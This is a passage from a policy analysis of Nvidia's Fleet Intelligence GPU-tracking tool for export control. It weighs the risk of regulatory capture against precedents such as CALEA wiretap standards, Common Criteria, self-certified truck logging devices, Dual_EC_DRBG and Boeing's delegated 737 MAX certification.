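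Press accounts differ on whom the rule covers. Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*, named Australia's IREN and the Dutch company Nebius as providers it could affect, which suggests that coverage depends on where a company has its headquarters. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* described a requirement for AI data centres outside the United States. If coverage depends on headquarters, an American company's data centre in Malaysia would be exempt. On either reading, the rule does not cover buyers who say they want the chips for their own use. Tom's Hardware reported that C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that smugglers had bought chips through research initiatives and shell companies.

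TecnoAndroid noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the company disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty.

The Commerce Department's remote access rule gives customers another reason to enrol. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped it win approval. If BIS begins to count enrolment in an applicant's favour, the tool will have an official role in licensing even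 if no rule mentions it.

The rule is meant to stop restricted users from renting chips in third countries. The tool only partly serves that purpose, because a chip's location does not show who is renting it. Nvidia has to control rentals by other means. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had warned neoclouds to cap their share of Chinese clients at 49%.

Nvidia also changed its management. A new chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board, which had already formed a committee on export controls. The chief security officer and a new vice president for intelligence and national security will report to Huang. None of the three will report to anyone outside the company. The compliance officer could take concerns about a large customer directly to the board, but the other two would normally take them to Huang, who had recently called Nvidia's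 dealings with Megaspeed "completely normal".

### How the system works

The customer first installs a small program, the agent, on each server that holds Nvidia chips and enrolls it with Nvidia's service, according to Nvidia's *Usage* page. The agent reads the chips' models, serial numbers, firmware versions, temperatures, power draw, workload levels and faults. It also reads the state of the server's processor, memory and network, according to Nvidia's *Architecture* page. It cannot change the server's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what data it collects.

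The agent sends its readings to Nvidia's cloud service, which displays them to the customer on a dashboard. A regular signal, or heartbeat, shows that each server is still online. The service stores the data for 365 days by default, and customers can change that period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

Nvidia's technical post from May 2026 does not explain how the service estimates a chip's location. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which drew on Reuters, reported that the service uses the delay in communication between the chip and Nvidia's servers. The estimate is reportedly about as accurate as one based on an internet address, which usually gives the right country but often the wrong city.

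That could be accurate enough for export control if Nvidia's servers are in the right places. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds would rule out China, because the chip could be at most 1,500 kilometres away and even Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away. If the nearest server were in Tokyo, a reply from Kuala Lumpur would take at least 35 milliseconds, and a chip in Shanghai on a slow connection could produce the same delay. Operators can also label a machine's site, so an auditor needs to know whether a reported location was measured or taken from the operator's label.

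On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also runs attestation, once a day or on demand. Nvidia later extended basic monitoring, but not attestation, to older chips such as the A100, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. The older Hopper generation includes the H200, which the United States has licensed for sale to China, and the H100, which C4ADS found among the chips moving along smuggling routes. The service can identify these chips only from ordinary software readings, which are weaker evidence than attestation.

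Nvidia cannot use the tool to switch off a smuggled chip. However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that the data might help the company work out how the chip was smuggled.

### How many chips it covers

Nvidia said the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips but did not publish how many chips its foreign neocloud customers hold. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* noted that without that total, nobody can calculate what share of those customers' chips the tool covers. The share would be about 10% if they hold one million chips and about 5% if they hold two million.

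As a share of all the data-centre chips Nvidia has sold, coverage is probably a few per cent at most. Companies asked BIS for permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China alone in the six months to May 2026. Those were requests from several companies and not completed sales, but they suggest the size of the market:

100,000 ÷ 3,400,000 ≈ 3%.

A single customer may have bought more chips than the tool covers. Megaspeed bought up to $13 billion worth of Nvidia servers. Smugglers took an estimated 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024, which implies a price of roughly $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. At those prices, $13 billion would buy between 260,000 and 360,000 chips. The range is rough because smuggled chips and openly bought servers may sell at different prices.

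Some of the 100,000 chips may never have left the United States, because one of the first customers was Lambda, an American cloud company. Coverage abroad should rise once Nvidia enforces the new requirement.

### Following one audit from chip to BIS

Suppose a Malaysian neocloud has bought 2,000 Blackwell chips under licence and BIS asks it to account for them. The company downloads an inventory report from its dashboard. According to Nvidia's documentation, the company chooses the time period and can also select particular sites or groups of machines. Nvidia's service signs the file and its creation time. Nvidia says BIS can then use free software to check that the report came from the service and that nobody has altered it since.

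| Step | Who could omit, delay or misread something | Could BIS notice without Nvidia's help? |
|---|---|---|
| BIS works out how many chips the company received | Nvidia, a server maker or a reseller could supply incomplete sales records | Often, from licence files, customs data and other sellers' records |
| The company enrols its servers | The company could enrol some late or leave them out | Yes, with a reliable list of serial numbers or a site visit |
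| The agent sends readings to Nvidia | The company or its network provider could interrupt them | Only by a site visit, because the readings go to Nvidia |
| Nvidia's service estimates location and checks identity | Nvidia could misread a delay or set a lenient threshold | Only by an inspection or a timing test of its own |
| The company downloads the report and sends it to BIS | The company could choose too narrow a scope or respond late | Yes, if BIS has its own list of chips and sets a deadline |
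| BIS reads the report | BIS could mistake a passed integrity check for proof of location | Yes, if its staff understand the tool |

BIS depends on Nvidia most at the fourth step. The signature proves that the report is the one Nvidia's service produced, but not that the service located the chips correctly or that the report lists every chip.

A list of chips from another source would therefore be the most useful check. Outsiders can compile at least part of such a list from trade records, as Bloomberg did in the Megaspeed case. Huang later said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, but an auditor would need something to compare that count with before relying on it.

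Several features of the tool would help an honest auditor. A machine stays in the inventory report after the customer removes it from the system, and Nvidia's *Get inventory report* page lists enrolment and removal dates among the report's contents. The service can automatically remove machines that have been offline for a long time, but Nvidia leaves this off by default and records each removal.

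The default storage period is less helpful. An investigation can last about two years, as the Megaspeed case has, and by then the service might have deleted the old readings an investigator asks for.

Software errors could also mislead an audit. According to the release notes, Nvidia fixed one fault that gave some GB200 chips duplicate serial numbers and another that stopped a server from sending its initial details if the software could not detect one of its chips. Such faults are normal in new software, and Nvidia disclosed them. But a duplicate serial number is more serious in an export audit than in maintenance, because it could make a chip appear to be missing or conceal that one is.

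### What Nvidia has not published

The design of the agent, the chips it supports and the format of the reports are public. Nvidia has not published the error rate of the location estimate, the positions of the servers that measure delay, or the results of any outside test. The open-source code covers only the agent, and Nvidia estimates location on its own servers.

An invented example shows why the error rate matters. Suppose smugglers have moved 500 of 100,000 enrolled chips, and the check catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would produce

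500 × 95% = 475 correct alarms and 99,500 × 1% = 995 false ones.

Two out of three alarms would be false. Nvidia could make the check more lenient to spare honest customers, but would then miss more smuggled chips. Nvidia would bear much of the harm from false alarms, through complaints and lost sales, while most of the harm from missed diversions would fall on the public. Even a well-meaning vendor would therefore tend to choose a more lenient threshold than a public authority would.

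Nvidia has also not said how long a machine can go without reporting before anyone must explain why. A machine may stop reporting because of a power cut, maintenance, a cancelled contract or theft. A rule might give the operator two days to restore the signal and two weeks to show the machine to an inspector. Without such deadlines, Nvidia and its customer decide how to handle each case. Nvidia has not published a procedure for alerting BIS between audits either, so it could see hundreds of machines go offline in March and BIS might not find out until September.

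It is also unclear who gets the location data. Under the terms Bloomberg described in early November, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software. The mandatory version may work differently. Nvidia has described a tool that customers use for BIS audits, but has not said whether BIS can see the raw readings or only the reports that customers download.

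Foreign governments also lack this information. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Malaysian officials would be well placed to inspect a data centre in their country quickly if they knew it existed.

### The case for vendor-run monitoring

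Speed is the clearest advantage of company-run monitoring. Nvidia took about a year to turn an optional product into a requirement for foreign customers. Congress had more time than that and still had not passed the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department a further year after enactment to require basic tracking. BIS would also need money and engineers it currently lacks to build its own system.

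Nvidia offers the service for free, which removes one reason for small cloud companies to resist it. Taxpayers do not pay for the software either. Nvidia may recover the cost through chip prices, but this cost is probably tiny compared with its revenue.

Nvidia also makes the chips' certificates and holds the firmware values needed for attestation, which no outside monitor can easily replace. A public monitoring service would have to get both from Nvidia, so any arrangement would still depend on the company to some extent.

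Nvidia can also put pressure on buyers whom US officials cannot easily reach. A foreign company may ignore a letter from BIS but will hesitate to risk its chip supply. Nvidia has reportedly used this power for compliance already, telling its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries as US controls tightened.

Export law also gives the seller a reason to look for diversion. A company can face penalties if it sells chips knowing they will go to a prohibited buyer, and US rules treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. Nvidia would find it hard to claim ignorance if its own servers had recorded the diversion. But the same liability could tempt a company to collect less data or avoid studying it closely, so liability works best when the law also requires the company to keep the data and act on it.

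### The case against it

The main objection is that Nvidia earns money from the customers it monitors. It receives the same price for a chip that stays in Malaysia as for one that goes to Shanghai, but it could lose years of orders if it reports a large customer. A scandal could cost it more than the customer is worth, as its management learned from the hearings in December 2026. But that deterrent depends on someone outside the company discovering the diversion.

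Lock-in would take longer to develop. Fleet Intelligence monitors only Nvidia's data-centre chips, so AMD and other designers would need their own tools. If BIS trains its staff on Nvidia's reports and designs its audits around them, switching to another system will be expensive. Customers would depend on Nvidia in a different way, because it decides how many chips they get and would also see how heavily they use the ones they have. Nvidia says it will gather anonymous fault data from across its customers to predict failures. That could benefit customers, but it also gives Nvidia commercial knowledge that its rivals cannot match.

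Fleet Intelligence, a voluntary tool, may also become the legal standard before anyone has tested it for that purpose. The Chip Security Act is set to require what Eastland calls "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", and Fleet Intelligence already offers both functions. Nvidia's trade association had earlier called tracking untested, but after Huang's Senate hearing Nvidia promoted the tool as a "new piece of technology". The Commerce Department could accept the tool's reports as proof of compliance, much as US transport officials let makers of truck logging devices certify their own products.

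This would save time, but it could write the product's limits into law. Regulators might accept yearly storage because Nvidia offers it, or leave older chips without attestation because Nvidia does not support them, and the rule could then be too weak against smugglers. It could also be too burdensome for Nvidia's smaller competitors, which might have to copy features that Nvidia developed for fleet maintenance and that do little to detect diversion.

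These objections apply less to a tool that supplements government inspections than to one that replaces them. As of early December 2026, Fleet Intelligence was a supplement, at least formally. Nvidia said it would continue to inspect customers' sites, and BIS kept its powers to investigate. But site visits are expensive, so an understaffed agency has a reason to rely on downloaded reports instead.

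### Conduct that would show capture or count against it

Nothing Nvidia has announced so far amounts to regulatory capture, because a company does not change public policy just by building a monitoring tool and requiring customers to use it.

The first good opportunity to look for evidence of capture would come when the Commerce Department writes its rules. Suppose officials proposed independent tests of location accuracy, Nvidia argued against them in private, and the final rule accepted the company's reports untested. If Nvidia's records showed that the tests were practical, that would be strong evidence of information capture. A long deadline for explaining missing signals would be weaker evidence, because network operators might have given officials good reasons for it.

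Enforcement would provide further evidence. It would be suspicious if small customers lost their supply after a few days of missing signals while large ones got months, especially if BIS knew about the difference and did nothing. It would also be a bad sign if BIS stopped visiting sites that had filed clean reports and let Nvidia decide which failures to report.

Evidence against capture would have to involve something that hurt Nvidia's interests or reduced its control. For example, Nvidia might report a major customer before journalists did, or BIS might insist on raw data over Nvidia's objections. Commerce could let outside laboratories test the tool and publish the error rates, and could write a standard that competing tools can meet. BIS could also run its own measuring servers to check Nvidia's location estimates instead of taking them on trust.

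Smugglers sometimes evade honest monitors, so finding a smuggled chip would not by itself prove regulatory capture. An investigator would also need to learn what Nvidia and BIS knew about the chip, when they knew it and what they did next.

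## How industry-written standards shaped earlier technical mandates

A law that requires monitoring usually describes the required result with a word such as "reliable" or "feasible". Engineers then decide what the word means in a technical standard, which sets measurements, message formats and pass marks. Legislators have good reason to leave these details to engineers, since a statute that fixed them would soon be out of date. But companies that lost the argument over a law can regain some of what they wanted by influencing the standard. The Chip Security Act would leave a great deal to a standard, because it requires verification only as far as practicable.

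### The choices in a chip monitoring standard

Anyone writing a standard for chip monitoring has to make at least six choices. The options below are invented, but each lenient one could sound reasonable to a legislator.

| Choice | Lenient option | Strict option |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Only new chips that support attestation | Every export-controlled chip, with inspections for older ones |
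| Accuracy of location | A reply within 20 milliseconds | A reply within 10 milliseconds |
| Interval between checks | 30 days | One day |
| Missing signals | The operator has 30 days to explain | The operator has three days to restore the signal or show the machine |
| Keys and logs | The chip designer holds both and deletes logs after a year | The authority keeps its own copy of the logs, and an outside body audits the use of the keys |
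| Test laboratories | The company picks any laboratory | The authority approves laboratories and assigns them |

A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out the chip being in China, but a 20-millisecond reply does not, because it only places the chip within 3,000 kilometres of the server and Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometres away.

The interval and the grace period also add up:

longest absence before anyone must explain it = interval between checks + grace period.

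The total is 4 days (1 + 3) under the strict options and 60 days (30 + 30) under the lenient ones, and 60 days is ample time to ship a server abroad.

A standard must also state how well a device should resist tampering. Ansari argues for devices that show evidence of tampering rather than devices that nobody can break into, and compares this to how international nuclear inspectors work. This is sensible, but it makes inspections more important because someone has to look for the evidence. O'Gara and colleagues add that a mechanism has to suit many chip designs and network layouts. A chip designer could use that requirement to argue for the loosest common rule, but a rule built around one company's design would shut out its competitors.

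### The wiretap law of 1994

The United States has already required an industry to build monitoring functions into its equipment. Under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), telephone companies must be able to isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to police who have a court order. They must also deliver "call-identifying information", such as the numbers a suspect dials, if it is "reasonably available". Congress passed the law after the FBI listed 183 cases in which technical obstacles had prevented a full wiretap or trace.

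Congress barred law enforcement agencies from dictating how companies design their equipment. It also created a safe harbour under which a company that followed a published industry standard complied with the law. Anyone who found the standard deficient could ask the Federal Communications Commission to change it. Judge Tatel (2000), in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, described this arrangement as giving the industry "the first crack at developing standards".

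The FBI published a list of its needs in 1996. In December 1997 the Telecommunications Industry Association, a trade and standards body, published the standard J-STD-025. It included many of the functions the FBI had requested but left out nine that the FBI considered essential. One would have let agents hear people on hold during a conference call, and another would have captured digits that a suspect dialled after a call connected.

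The standard also defined "reasonably available", which Congress had not done. The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) explains that information met the definition if it was present at an "intercept access point" for processing calls. The FBI objected that this definition let companies limit what agents received by choosing where to put these points. A trade group replied that a company that did this would breach the standard.

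J-STD-025 required companies to provide two functions that civil liberties groups thought went beyond the law. One reported which antenna tower a mobile phone used at the start and end of a call, and the other covered digital packet data. The groups asked the FCC to remove both. The FBI's wishes were therefore not the same as the public interest, and the lack of a function the FBI wanted is not in itself evidence of capture.

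In August 1999 the FCC kept the two functions the civil liberties groups opposed, tower locations and packet data, and added six of the nine the FBI wanted. Trade associations and privacy groups sued. A year later the court upheld the two original functions but struck down four of the added ones, because the FCC had not explained why the law required them or what was wrong with the industry's definitions.

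The court also criticised the FCC's treatment of costs. The regulator had relied on five software suppliers, who expected to earn $916 million from the basic standard and $414 million from the FBI's additions. It called each addition "not so exorbitant", although together they would raise the cost by

$414 million ÷ $916 million ≈ 45%.

The FCC's *Order on Remand* (2002) restored all four functions with fuller reasons and set a deadline of 30 June 2002, nearly eight years after Congress passed the law. The industry lost most of the argument but gained several years, although privacy groups' legal challenges and the FCC's poor explanation of its first decision also contributed to the delay. The safe harbour still gave the industry's draft a legal advantage, because the FCC had to justify each change to it and the industry did not have to justify what it had left out.

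### One vote for the FBI

The FBI joined the industry's standards groups but had little power in them, with only one vote in each. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's audit *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) found that slow agreement on standards was the main reason landline networks were still not ready. The FBI stopped actively participating in work on a wireless data standard in February 2003, after the group had rejected its contributions several times. Some phone companies adopted the resulting standard anyway because no other official one existed.

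Phone companies also complained to the auditors that the FBI was slow to define its needs, and one said the FBI delayed standards by insisting that all its needs be met at once. The FBI replied that its needs were well known and changed only when companies introduced new services.

The FCC could have acted as a check on the standards groups, but it waited for complaints. In its 2006 *Second Report and Order and Memorandum Opinion and Order*, it called it "premature" to intervene in new standards for internet services before anyone had filed a formal petition. If the Commerce Department took the same approach to chips, it would learn of a weak standard only after the industry had built products to it.

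### Public payment without public control

Congress set aside nearly $500 million to adapt older telephone equipment for wiretapping. The FBI spent $451.7 million of it on software licences so that phone companies could install the new functions at no charge, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008). The FBI negotiated prices far below the manufacturers' opening bids, but the manufacturers refused to supply adequate cost data, and the auditors could never tell whether the final prices were reasonable.

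By 2006 the FBI estimated that the licensed software was active on only 10–20% of landline switches, the machines that connect calls, compared with about 90% of newer mobile ones. Under the law, equipment from before 1995 counted as compliant until the government agreed to pay for its conversion, so phone companies had good reason to wait. Two of them accepted $2.9 million and $1.6 million to activate the software, roughly $2,500 a switch. Another asked for $170 million, which the FBI considered unjustified.

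The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the two companies then certified their own upgrades and that the FBI did not test the switches to confirm them. National compliance figures were also uncertain, because phone companies did not have to report how many of their switches complied and the FCC did not know how many phone companies there were.

The damage to police work seems to have been modest. Almost 90% of wiretaps were on mobile networks by 2006, and the auditors saw little effect on criminal investigations. But the payments are a warning for chip monitoring, because the government paid for the work and still depended on manufacturers for the price and on phone companies for proof that the work was done. That dependence resembles information capture, although the audits describe ordinary commercial secrecy rather than a plan to mislead the FBI.

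### Security certificates that vendors pay for

Governments and companies often rely on Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and network equipment. The vendor chooses and pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate its product, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. The public can usually read a summary of the evaluation, but the details stay confidential.

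The vendor also has considerable influence over what the laboratory tests, because it writes the security target, a document that lists the threats the product should resist. For some types of product, a common set of requirements limits what the vendor can choose. Where none exists, a certificate may show little more than that the product meets the vendor's own description. For example, a location check could pass an evaluation that assumed an honest owner and still fail against a smuggler.

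In 2008 the Cambridge researchers Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson found that card payment terminals widely used in Britain did not adequately protect customers' card details and PINs, even though the terminals had passed security evaluations. The British banks' trade association described the terminals as evaluated under Common Criteria, but the national authority had not certified them. The evaluation reports were secret, so outsiders could not learn what the laboratories had missed.

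Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson blamed the system's incentives as well as its engineering, since a vendor can take its business to a more lenient laboratory. Their study fits the theory of client-pays monitoring but does not isolate the effect of payment. The requirements may have been too narrow, and a government-paid laboratory might have made the same mistake. The secrecy is a clearer fault, because it prevented anyone from determining which explanation was right.

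### Truck logging devices certified by their makers

Most commercial truck drivers in the United States must use an electronic logging device to record their working hours. Federal officials wrote the technical requirements, so this case is about who tests the devices, not who writes the standard. Manufacturers have certified their own products and registered them with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) since February 2016, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*.

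The customer who buys the device is also the one it monitors, a weakness that chip monitoring could share. A trucking company that wants its drivers to work longer than the law allows may prefer a device that is easy to cheat. Some vendors reportedly called trucking companies and offered to help them evade the limits, according to CCJ's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze*. A data centre operator that planned to divert chips would have a similar reason to prefer a lenient location service.

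About 1,050 electronic logging devices were on the register in May 2026, and the regulator had revoked more than 250 others, according to FreightWaves' *79 ELDs revoked since January. 12 more just hit the list* (2026). In November it revoked 121 more at once, equal to 12% of the May register, and manufacturers withdrew another 12, according to Land Line's *A 'historic' crackdown*. Officials had found support lines that would erase driving time and add false rest breaks while the driver was on the road. Other systems uploaded false logs during roadside inspections or showed trucks moving at 130 miles per hour.

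These figures don't show how common fraud was. The regulator rarely gives its reasons for revoking a particular device, and some manufacturers had made fixable mistakes. Land Line's *Revoked ELD placed back on FMCSA's approved list* (2026) describes a device that returned to the register less than three months after its revocation. Trade publications also disagree on the number of revocations in 2025. Land Line counted 38 for the whole year, but Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025) counted 62 by early December.

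The regulator announced a new vetting process on 1 December 2025. Its staff now check an applicant's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device. They also compare each application with the list of revoked products, which matters because some manufacturers had re-registered revoked devices. But the reform did not introduce the independent certification that Canada requires (Wiseman, 2025, *FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process*).

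Electronic logging devices were still not independently tested in mid-2026. Mondaq's *FMCSA Makes Rule Changes Regarding Electronic Logging Devices In Commercial Vehicles* (2026) pointed out that different brands often run the same faulty software, so revoking one brand may leave the fault in use under another. The manufacturer has already sold the device by the time it is revoked, and trucking companies have 60 days to replace it, usually at their own expense.

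This evidence does not prove capture. Self-certification may have served the public badly, but the trade press accounts do not show that device makers lobbied for it. The comparison with chips is also imperfect. Nvidia could not disappear and return under another name, as a small software company can, and a scandal would do it far more damage. On the other hand, a false report about a data centre abroad would be harder to catch than a false truck log, because police stop trucks every day and can compare the log with the driver in front of them.

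### Industry bodies that a chip standard may draw on

The authors of a chip standard would probably borrow from existing work on hardware security. Three sources are especially relevant.

The Trusted Computing Group, a consortium of technology companies, writes the specification for the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that supports attestation and is found in most modern PCs. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra, a design for a root of trust, which is the part of a chip that holds the chip's identity and checks its software at startup. Ansari mentions Caliptra as a possible basis for a tamper-resistant processor that would monitor an AI chip.

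The Open Compute Project, an organisation in which companies share designs for data centre equipment, runs a security review programme called S.A.F.E. A manufacturer hires a reviewer from an approved list to examine the firmware, the low-level software that controls a device.

| Body | Who decides | Who pays for reviews | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Computing Group | Member companies; the top tier of members has board seats and the lowest has no vote | The vendor, when it seeks certification | Specifications and a list of certified products |
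| Caliptra | A technical committee led by the founding companies | Each company that builds the design into a chip | The design and its source code |
| Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme | A technical committee approves reviewers and sets the scope of reviews | The device manufacturer | A short report with unresolved vulnerabilities, but not the full review |

The Open Compute Project's programme has the basic weakness of client-pays monitoring, since the manufacturer selects its reviewer. It reduces the risk by publishing serious unresolved flaws and a digital fingerprint of the firmware, which customers can use to check that their devices run the version the reviewer examined. Neither a Common Criteria summary nor the self-certification of a truck logging device gives customers as much information.

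Caliptra goes further because anyone can inspect its design. But open-source code does not prove that a finished chip contains the same circuits, or determine who controls the keys once the chip is in use.

Another difficulty with borrowing from any of these bodies is that their members want to protect a computer's owner from hackers, dishonest suppliers and thieves, while export monitoring must also work when the owner is trying to cheat. Large cloud companies share the public's interest in protecting owners, and they have the technical staff and buying power to insist on it. But they may not want a standard used to monitor them, so their good record on ordinary security is weak evidence that they would write a strict one for monitoring.

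### The committee for Europe's AI standards

The European Union takes a similar approach to AI software. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC assigned the drafting to a joint committee, JTC 21.

In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, identified 143 members of the committee. It found that 55% of them worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Taking part requires travel and many hours of unpaid technical work, which a large company can afford more easily than a charity.

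Counting committee members by employer overstates the companies' formal power. National standards bodies cast the final votes, and knowing who employs a committee member does not establish what that person argued for. The European Commission can also refuse to recognise a standard, and it can adopt its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver adequate ones. But national bodies rely on the same experts for advice, and the Commission would need technical staff to write a substitute. Like the FCC under CALEA, it would start from a text that industry experts had largely shaped.

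### Whether outsiders know enough to write a standard

Companies argue that outsiders would write standards that do not work. The argument has some merit: FBI agents could not have designed the message formats for every telephone switch, and a chip rule that ignored network delays would produce thousands of false alarms. SBC, a large phone company, told the FCC that its own experts could judge better than the FBI whether a wiretap product would work on its network, noting that the FBI had tested the product with a small rural company whose network was very different.

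The trade groups used this argument again when the FCC reconsidered the four functions. One urged the FCC to "defer to the experts" on the meaning of the law's terms. The Justice Department replied that engineers know how to carry out a legal duty but have no special authority to decide what the duty is. The FCC refused to defer, because Congress had asked it to settle such disagreements.

That distinction applies well to chips. Engineers can say how many honest customers a 10-millisecond limit would wrongly flag. Deciding how many false alarms to accept to catch one more smuggler is a policy question, and companies have no better claim to answer it than anyone else. But officials need the companies' error rates to answer it properly, and a company can supply those selectively.

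Governments can also gain expertise. After years of losing votes, the FBI reorganised its test team, hired engineers and bought equipment that automated part of the work. Officials told the auditors that the team could then run many more tests each year. But cooperation was voluntary, so the FBI could test only the products of phone companies that agreed.

Having a government agency write the standards also carries risks. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four methods of generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

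The method used two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step it took a secret number s, produced its output from s × Q and calculated its next secret from s × P. Outsiders could not work out s from the output. But suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = d × Q. That person could recover the next secret from the output, because

d × (s × Q) = s × P.

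Anyone who knew d could then predict every later number and read messages that depended on them. In 2007, two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that this was possible. Nobody outside the NSA has proved that the agency knew d, but in 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that it had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST dropped the method in 2014.

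The suspected influence came from an intelligence agency, so this was not regulatory capture by industry. The episode weakens the case for excluding companies, because industry experts found the flaw in a public agency's standard. It also makes foreign customers' suspicion of a US tracking standard more reasonable. Publishing the method allowed outsiders to find the weakness within about a year, but the weakness stayed in the standard for seven more. Publication would protect a chip standard only if someone also had the authority and the duty to correct reported flaws.

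## Official inquiries into aviation, offshore drilling and nuclear regulators

Official inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident all examined regulators that knew less than the companies they supervised. A chip monitoring authority would probably also know less than the companies it supervised.

### Boeing employees acting for the aviation regulator

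The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design in the United States, but it has too few engineers to check every part. The law lets it delegate much of the work to a unit of the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees approve designs and issue certificates on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA sets the standards and audits the unit. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post that defends delegation, compares roughly 400 FAA certification engineers with 40,000 to 45,000 engineers at Boeing. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 people in Boeing's unit.

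The two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved flight control software called MCAS, which Boeing had added because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. The software moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

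*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how Boeing came to play down the MCAS software. In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS to outsiders. Their notes recorded a concern that calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to call it MCAS internally and present it to regulators as an addition to an older system. A member of the delegated unit, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed.

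Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid extra pilot training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS that could also act at low speed. The same day, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing about the change. A jury later acquitted him of fraud, and his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change either.

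This evidence comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture than anything yet public about chips. The notes record a motive, and the FAA approved a manual and a training plan based on facts that Boeing had selected, which is information capture. However, Boeing's engineers seem to have believed that pilots could handle a fault in MCAS, so the documents are evidence that Boeing intended to avoid training costs, not that it intended to sell an unsafe aircraft.

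The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), quotes its central finding, which blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee obtained a 2016 survey in which 39% of the unit members who responded perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The majority staff belonged to one political party, but they published many of the documents supporting their findings.

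Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves each member of the unit, and a company that interferes with their work can face penalties. Congress also ordered an outside review. For *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), an FAA expert panel drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish members through salary decisions and furlough rankings. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing to carry out.

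The FAA had meanwhile taken back one task, issuing an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. It did so for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. FAA officials tried to return the task in August 2023, but View from the Wing reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found no objective criteria behind the attempt. For the 787, the officials had relied on only three inspections. The effort ended when a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight in January 2024.

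The second attempt was based on better evidence. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft on alternating weeks, as the FAA (2025) had announced. This let the agency compare the two sets of inspectors' findings on aircraft from the same factories. After eight months of comparable results, the FAA (2026) returned the task to Boeing in full from 20 July. However, the agency's announcement gave no figures, and Boeing's staff may have been more careful than usual because they knew the FAA would compare their findings with its own.

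An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design. In the MAX, the approved design was the problem, so letting Boeing issue these certificates again did not restore the conditions that produced MCAS. Delegated approval of designs never stopped, and the FAA renewed Boeing's overall authority for three years in May 2025.

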